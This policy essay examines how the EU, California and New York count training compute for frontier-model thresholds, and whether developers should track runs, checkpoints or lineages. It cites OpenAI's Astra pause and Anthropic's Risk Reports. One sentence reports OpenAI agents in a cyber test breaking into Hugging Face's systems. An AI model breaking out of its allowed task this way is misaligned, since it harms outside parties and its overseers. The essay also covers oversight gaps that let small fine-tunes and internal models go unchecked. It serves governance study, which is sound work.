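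Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment to the Act that took effect a few days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, did not roll back any rules that already applied.

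### A model that passes the threshold during RL

Suppose a large developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining, 0.5 × 10²⁵ on mid-training and context extension, and 5 × 10²⁵ on RL. No single stage reaches 10²⁶, but the total is

(6 + 0.5 + 5) × 10²⁵ = 1.15 × 10²⁶.

Pretraining alone uses six times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, in practice around when it plans the pretraining run. The notice must give the total compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. It doesn't have to break the total down by stage, so the Commission might not learn that RL took 43% of the compute.

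In California and New York, the model passes 10²⁶ only when RL is 70% complete. New York's law can apply earlier, because its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute. A developer that planned all three stages would be a frontier developer from the start, while one that first planned a small RL run and then extended it would become one later.

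Under the US order, the amount of compute counted would have depended on what "trained" included. The most natural reading covers every stage, but a developer could have argued that each run was separate.

The result also depends on what counts as RL compute. Suppose four-fifths of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP went to generating attempts and the rest to updating the weights. If only the updates counted, the total would be 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the state thresholds. The EU guidelines appear to count the compute used to generate the attempts, since the attempts are private synthetic data. New York's text refers only to "computing for" RL. That probably includes generating the attempts, but the law has no annex like the EU's to confirm it.

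Estimates also have errors, and the Commission accepts a figure within 30% of the developer's best estimate. For this model, that would allow a true total from about 0.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶. New York's definition doesn't set a margin or a method, so two careful engineers could disagree about whether the law covers the model.

### Five products and a small student

The same pretraining can lead to several models. In the table below, every case except the students starts from the base model that took 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second column uses the EU's counting method.

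| Case | Compute per model | Above the EU threshold? | Above the state threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five products, each with 5 × 10²⁵ of RL | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Five products, each with 1 × 10²⁵ of RL | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Probably not |
| Another company adds 5 × 10²⁵ of RL | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, but perhaps with no covered developer |
| Small student, teacher's text used as written | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
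| Small student, best of ten samples used | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

In the second case, the developer uses the same total compute as in the original example, but no single product reaches 10²⁶. New York's wording counts the compute from the series of modifications that produced a model, and the RL for one product was not part of training the other four. A regulator might argue for adding the branches together, but the statute doesn't clearly support that.

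The European Commission, by contrast, treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model's lifecycle and all later development by the same company as part of it. The developer therefore has to assess the risks of all five branches, however little RL each one received.

The Commission normally treats a company that further trains another company's model as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For this base model, a third is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so adding 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the threshold and adding 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not.

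However, a company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company that adds 1 × 10²⁵ would then become a provider, so its duties would depend on whether it knew or could estimate the original model's compute.

The state laws have a different problem when two companies share the work. The first company used 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second used 5 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the finished model. But New York defines a frontier developer by how much compute that person has used or intends to use. On one reading, the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers'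 models are clearly outside it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The students in the last two rows each have 70 billion parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A trillion of those tokens come from a teacher that has a trillion active parameters and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the teacher's text adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU total is 8.3 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. If the developer has the teacher write ten versions of each text and keeps only the best, generation takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the total rises to 2.6 × 10²⁵. The teacher's own training doesn't count in either case. If the synthetic text were publicly accessible, generating it wouldn't count either.

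New York's original law would have covered such students directly, if their developer had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it included smaller models trained on a frontier model or its output to have similar capabilities. The amended law excludes these students because each took about a sixteenth of 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

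The distillation exclusion could also matter for frontier models. DeepSeek-V4's pretraining used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% short of the EU threshold. DeepSeek later distilled specialist models into one. If those specialists are teachers in the Commission's sense, their training doesn't count toward the total, but the distillation run does. If DeepSeek had averaged the specialists' weights instead, all of their training would have counted.

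### Do the thresholds measure the right thing?

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs and reasoning models were improving quickly. Caputo argues that if capability no longer depends mainly on pretraining, the thresholds will miss important models, and more companies will be able to build such models. Caputo also doubts that the EU's phrase about cumulative compute can cover the new sources of progress without being stretched "quite far".

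The Commission's guidelines made much of that change a few months later by counting the compute used for fine-tuning, private synthetic data and, in effect, RL. The criticism is now much weaker for a model that gets half its ability from a compute-intensive RL stage. California and New York also name RL in their laws.

Cumulative counting leaves out inference compute, which is used when somebody runs the finished model. Repeated attempts, better tools and longer reasoning can all make a model succeed more often without adding to its training compute. Once the EU's rules cover a model, its developer must keep assessing its risks, but nobody has this duty for models below the threshold. These assessments should include what the model can do with more inference compute.

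The main defence of compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter, and the EU's rules are designed that way. A developer above 10²⁵ can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark scores. Safeguards don't count as evidence for this, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so the rules could still cover the small student.

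Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than this design suggests. The AI Office, which applies these rules, has too few staff to evaluate every general-purpose model, so it will probably use a clear cutoff to decide which ones to examine. This prediction seems right to me, and it makes the rules for counting compute more important.

The defenders have a better argument in the experiments on training stages. In Mao and colleagues' tests on OLMo 2, RL achieved far more after a full pretraining run than after a short one. Earlier compute can therefore indicate how much a later stage that uses little compute will achieve, even if it doesn't show what that stage will be. A regulator looking for models that could become dangerous after a little more training has good reason to start with those trained on the most compute. Distillation weakens this argument, because a student model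 can gain skills that its own compute wouldn't predict.

### Cheap late training and falling costs

A filter based on total compute can't detect a small change with a large effect. In *daVinci-Dev*, fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by about 18 points, and one pass through the fine-tuning data took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three millionths of 10²⁶.

How compute is counted matters less if the law already covers the model. The EU requires continuous risk assessment, and New York requires a new report before a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. But New York lets large developers set their own criteria for a substantial modification, so the outcome depends on how carefully they test after each stage.

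Outside modifiers are harder to catch. The one-third rule's threshold is about 80 times the share of pretraining compute that Maiwald and colleagues needed to restore viral sequence prediction in their largest filtered protein model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule is also only an indication of whether a modification meets the underlying test, which is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets that test as a case-by-case judgement, which would let the Commission act on a small but dangerous modification if it found out about it.

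Cheaper chips let more developers pass a fixed compute threshold. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs €40 million and the price of computing halves every year, the same run will cost €5 million three years later. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. A review was among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

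Better training methods have the opposite effect, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Suppose the compute needed halves every year. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year, below the state thresholds, and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below the EU's. Raising the EU threshold would exempt developers of ordinary models, but these efficient models would also fall below it sooner.

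The EU also defines the most advanced models relative to the current frontier, so a developer could argue in a few years that a model with today's best biological or cyber skills no longer qualifies, even though those skills would be just as dangerous. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem when it acknowledged, in findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. The European Commission can respond without a new law by designating individual models or changing the threshold.

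## Should developers track a run, a checkpoint or a whole lineage?

Legal thresholds determine which companies have duties, but developers still have to choose what to test and what to stop if a test goes badly. When one pretraining run led to one product, the choice was easy because the run, its last checkpoint and the released model were practically the same. Now that developers branch, merge and distil models, they can test one of the three and miss a danger in another.

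### One base, two branches and a student

Suppose Company A pretrains a base model that succeeds at a hazardous cyber task in 0.1% of attempts. It then trains two copies with RL. The assistant branch, trained on conversation and science questions, stays at 0.1%, and Company A releases it. The coding branch, trained on ordinary software tasks, reaches 40%. Company A keeps this branch for its own engineers but licenses 100,000 records of the branch's work to Company B. Company B fine-tunes a small model on those records, and the model's success rate rises from practically zero to 20%.

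| Unit tracked | Danger it catches | Danger it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Whatever pretraining gives both branches, and the coding branch's skill if RL counts as a run | The student, because B's fine-tuning is too small to stand out |
| Checkpoint | The skill of the exact weights tested | Skill that appears later or in another branch |
| Released model | What the public can do with the assistant | The coding branch, which only A's staff use |
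| Family sharing a base | Hazardous knowledge from the shared corpus, and how easily RL can build on it | The student, which has a different base |
| Lineage | The student's link to the coding branch | Skill that none of a model's ancestors showed |
| Developer | Everything A does with both branches, including who can use them | The student, which belongs to B |

If developers track runs, what they test depends on which training stages count as runs. If only pretraining counts, A tests the base model, but with 128 attempts at each of ten such tasks, it still has a 28% chance of seeing no success. If RL runs count too, A has a reason to test the coding branch. B's fine-tuning would probably fall outside both rules. If the records average 20,000 tokens and the student has 8 billion parameters, one pass through the records takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to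 pretrain Olmo 3.

A tester can measure a checkpoint directly, but the result soon goes out of date. Suppose the coding branch trains for 1,000 steps and its success rate stays near 0.1% until step 600, then climbs to 40% by step 700, much like the sudden rise in the Manufactoria experiment. A test at step 500 would find almost nothing, and by the time a test at step 1,000 found the skill, the model would have spent 300 steps running code in A's sandboxes with an ability nobody knew about. AISI also got noticeably different results from the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview it tested.

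A released model includes safeguards and tools as well as weights. Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two should be tested separately for misuse by customers, but they count as one model when assessing the risk of theft, because they share the same weights.

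Testing one model in a family can reveal something about the others. If the coding branch reaches 40%, A knows that one RL run can turn the base model into a capable attacker. A should then hesitate to publish the weights of the assistant branch, even though the assistant almost never succeeds, because somebody might retrain it in the same way. It also makes sense to decide on data filtering for the whole family, because a change to the pretraining corpus affects every branch.

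### What OpenAI paused in the Astra case

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to stop when it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

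OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for deployment. The company was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. Many individual Astra training and testing jobs on OpenAI's research machines were still on hold. The pause was also a response to a separate security incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI agents running a cyber test broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

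OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it judged Astra to have reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the software flaws used in that benchmark during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

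The case is weaker evidence about capability thresholds than some coverage suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was a Critical risk, which under its policy committed it to pausing development. In its post that day, OpenAI described only preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. In its September post, it dated the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident and said the purpose was to harden the training systems. We can't tell whether the Astra results alone would have led to a pause in RL.

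The case is more informative about whether to track runs, checkpoints or lineages. OpenAI held back RL runs and paused workloads, but nothing it published describes stopping a pretraining run. It says the RL runs it held longest were for future versions of Astra, so it could delay one branch of development while preparing an earlier version for release.

OpenAI decided which jobs to monitor based on the model's capability. Any RL training or evaluation with tools needed monitoring if the model was at least as capable as Sol. After 7 August, the rule covered all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference it covered. A rule like this would cover Company A's coding branch throughout its RL, whichever run it belonged to, as long as Company A knew roughly how capable the model was.

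### What triggers a new assessment?

The policy behind these decisions, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold and whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. That includes every frontier model the company plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees use it. It also includes an existing model if its conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI publishes the weights. If a model might pose a severe risk before release, the company picks a checkpoint during development to assess.

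The framework is less strict about incremental updates and distilled models, which it covers only if capability rises by an unexpectedly large amount. Once OpenAI has found that a model is below its High threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly.

This rule clears a model based on its ancestry. In the example, the base would pass, and the coding branch is a further-trained version of it. The separate rule about internal agents should still cover the coding branch, but a less prominent descendant with the same jump in skill might go untested, and a developer usually discovers an unexpected gain only by testing for one. The framework distinguishes automated "scalable" tests from slower "deep dives" by experts. Running the automated tests on every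 descendant would catch many of these gains.

OpenAI had a good reason not to rely on training runs. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on Californian and EU rules that kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

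The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, two weeks before it judged Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups safeguards by whether the company is using a model in research, internal deployment or external deployment.

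Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a former trigger based on training. From October 2024, the company aimed to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The increase in effective compute is the increase in compute multiplied by the increase in efficiency, so three times the compute with methods three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. In the example, an RL stage that doubled A's total compute would reach the fourfold mark only if A's methods also became twice as efficient. Otherwise, the coding branch could wait up to six months for a full assessment. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to test more often and less thoroughly.

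The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. The report also covers internally deployed models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from misalignment (acting against the developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings or from automated research. It automatically includes any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

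If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis, so slow testing would delay publication. Offensive cyber skill and biological knowledge do not by themselves bring an internal model into scope. A's coding branch would probably qualify only if A's staff relied on it enough for misalignment to become a serious risk, or if it greatly sped up A's research.

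The consequences of a bad result have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that one developer's pause could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it may choose to pause in others.

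Google DeepMind also defines its thresholds by capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by an AI evaluation group, describes version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework as of December 2025. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. It has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. METR lists DeepMind among nine companies whose policies address when to evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

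### Anthropic's unreleased models

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much a company can miss, or leave the public unaware of, if it assesses only the models it releases. The report was published on 14 August and, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, had a coverage date of 15 July, the longest gap the company's policy allows. Anthropic's most capable model on that date was Model 2, which it used only internally. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes a second unreleased model, Model 1.

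Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff were already using Model 2 heavily for work such as coding and agentic tasks. The company found the model noticeably better at many internal tasks, and told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

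In effect, a Risk Report assesses the developer at a particular date. The policy requires each report to cover the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions", and lets the company analyse similar models together. Later assessments can build on the report. For example, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers back to the August report in explaining why Anthropic had become less certain about risk.

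A snapshot of this kind can miss a model that is still in training. If A followed Anthropic's policy, its coding branch would become a candidate for the report when staff began using it, not when its skill appeared at step 700. If staff began using it the day after the coverage date, A might not describe it publicly until the next report, unless it decided before then that the model posed significantly greater risks. That next report would have to explain how A had decided to deploy it. OpenAI's monitoring rule applies earlier, because it covers RL training itself.

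### The case for tracking runs

A run has an owner, a budget and a start date. Someone has to request the machines and approve the cost, so a company can require a safety review before training begins. A checkpoint doesn't exist until some training is done, and a lineage that crosses companies has no single owner. A company can also stop a run. OpenAI could hold back its largest RL run because it had planned it and knew what the run needed.

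Large pretraining runs are rare and hard to hide. A board or a regulator could follow every one of them, but could not feasibly follow every checkpoint. Since RL tends to achieve more after longer pretraining, most models with dangerous potential are likely to come from these large runs.

The Astra case extends this argument to large RL runs, which companies also plan and pay for in advance, but the argument does not go much further. Anthropic trains many exploratory versions, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back several small experimental runs. Outsiders could not follow all of these, and a fine-tuning job like Company B's is even smaller.

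Another weakness is that a run's plan describes its purpose better than its effects. The owner of A's coding run expects it to improve programming and has no particular reason to ask for a cyber review. Plans also change. The Olmo 3 team tripled the length of its best RL run after the first release, so a review based on the original plan would have covered only the first third. A developer who relies on tracking runs needs to review them again when they are extended, and to test for skills nobody was trying to produce.

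### What a lineage record would add

A lineage record is most useful after somebody has found a problem. Once A has measured a 40% success rate in its coding branch, it can use the record to find and retest any models merged with that branch, and to warn B about the student. B can also use the record to trace a capability backwards. If its student succeeds 20% of the time although its own base almost never did, the record lets B identify A's data as a likely source.

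The record would also show whether a model pretrained on filtered data had later learned from an unfiltered teacher, which would be a reason to test its biology capabilities. But the absence of dangerous capabilities in a model's ancestors is weak evidence that the model is safe. Every ancestor of the coding branch had a success rate of 0.1% or less.

A useful entry in a lineage record would need to name the checkpoint that training started from, the sources of the data, the reward, and any other model that wrote, selected or graded the data. Within one company, this mostly requires consistent record-keeping. Ettinger and colleagues published much of this information for Olmo 3. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI search them for problems as it prepares for automated research. These logs could supply much of the lineage record.

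The work still grows quickly with the number of branches. A model merged from ten specialists, each with its own SFT and RL, has at least 22 stages to record: pretraining, two for each specialist, and the merger. Each of these stages may use data from several other models.

### Secrecy and unclear edges

When a lineage spans several companies, the main obstacle to tracking it is secrecy. Company A may refuse to tell Company B how it trained the coding branch, because its training methods are worth money. Company B may want to hide that it used A's outputs, especially if A's terms forbid it. When the US agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models, outsiders had no shared records to check the accusations or denials against. A detailed public record could also be dangerous, because it might show exactly which data and rewards had made a model good at attacking computers.

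Confidential review could solve part of this problem. Anthropic withholds some details of its training methods from its public Risk Reports, but its policy lets outside reviewers read versions with few or no redactions. The reviewers publish their conclusions and keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. The policy normally requires this review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A reviewer at A also wouldn't see B's records, so someone would need permission to compare the two.

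Deciding where a lineage ends is also hard. Web pages now include a lot of text that models wrote, and a pretraining corpus may contain some from every popular chatbot. If training on any of this text counted as descent, nearly every new model would descend from nearly every older one, and the record would not help developers choose what to retest.

Counting only sources that supply a minimum share of the training data would be simple but could exclude important ones, such as the sixty worked solutions that Cai and colleagues used. Models that act as judges are another difficult case. A judge that marks each RL attempt pass or fail supplies at most one bit per attempt, far less than a teacher that writes out the solution, but over a long run its judgements can still determine which skills the trained model keeps.

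As a practical compromise, developers could record every model they deliberately used to write, select or grade training data, however little data was involved, and only estimate how much AI-written text came in with ordinary web pages. Under this rule, the student's record would include A's coding branch, and neither company would have to trace the author of every web page. But the rule depends on developers being honest and well informed. If B had bought the records from an intermediary who described them as the work of human programmers, its lineage record would be wrong, and B could discover the student's cyber skill only by testing the student.
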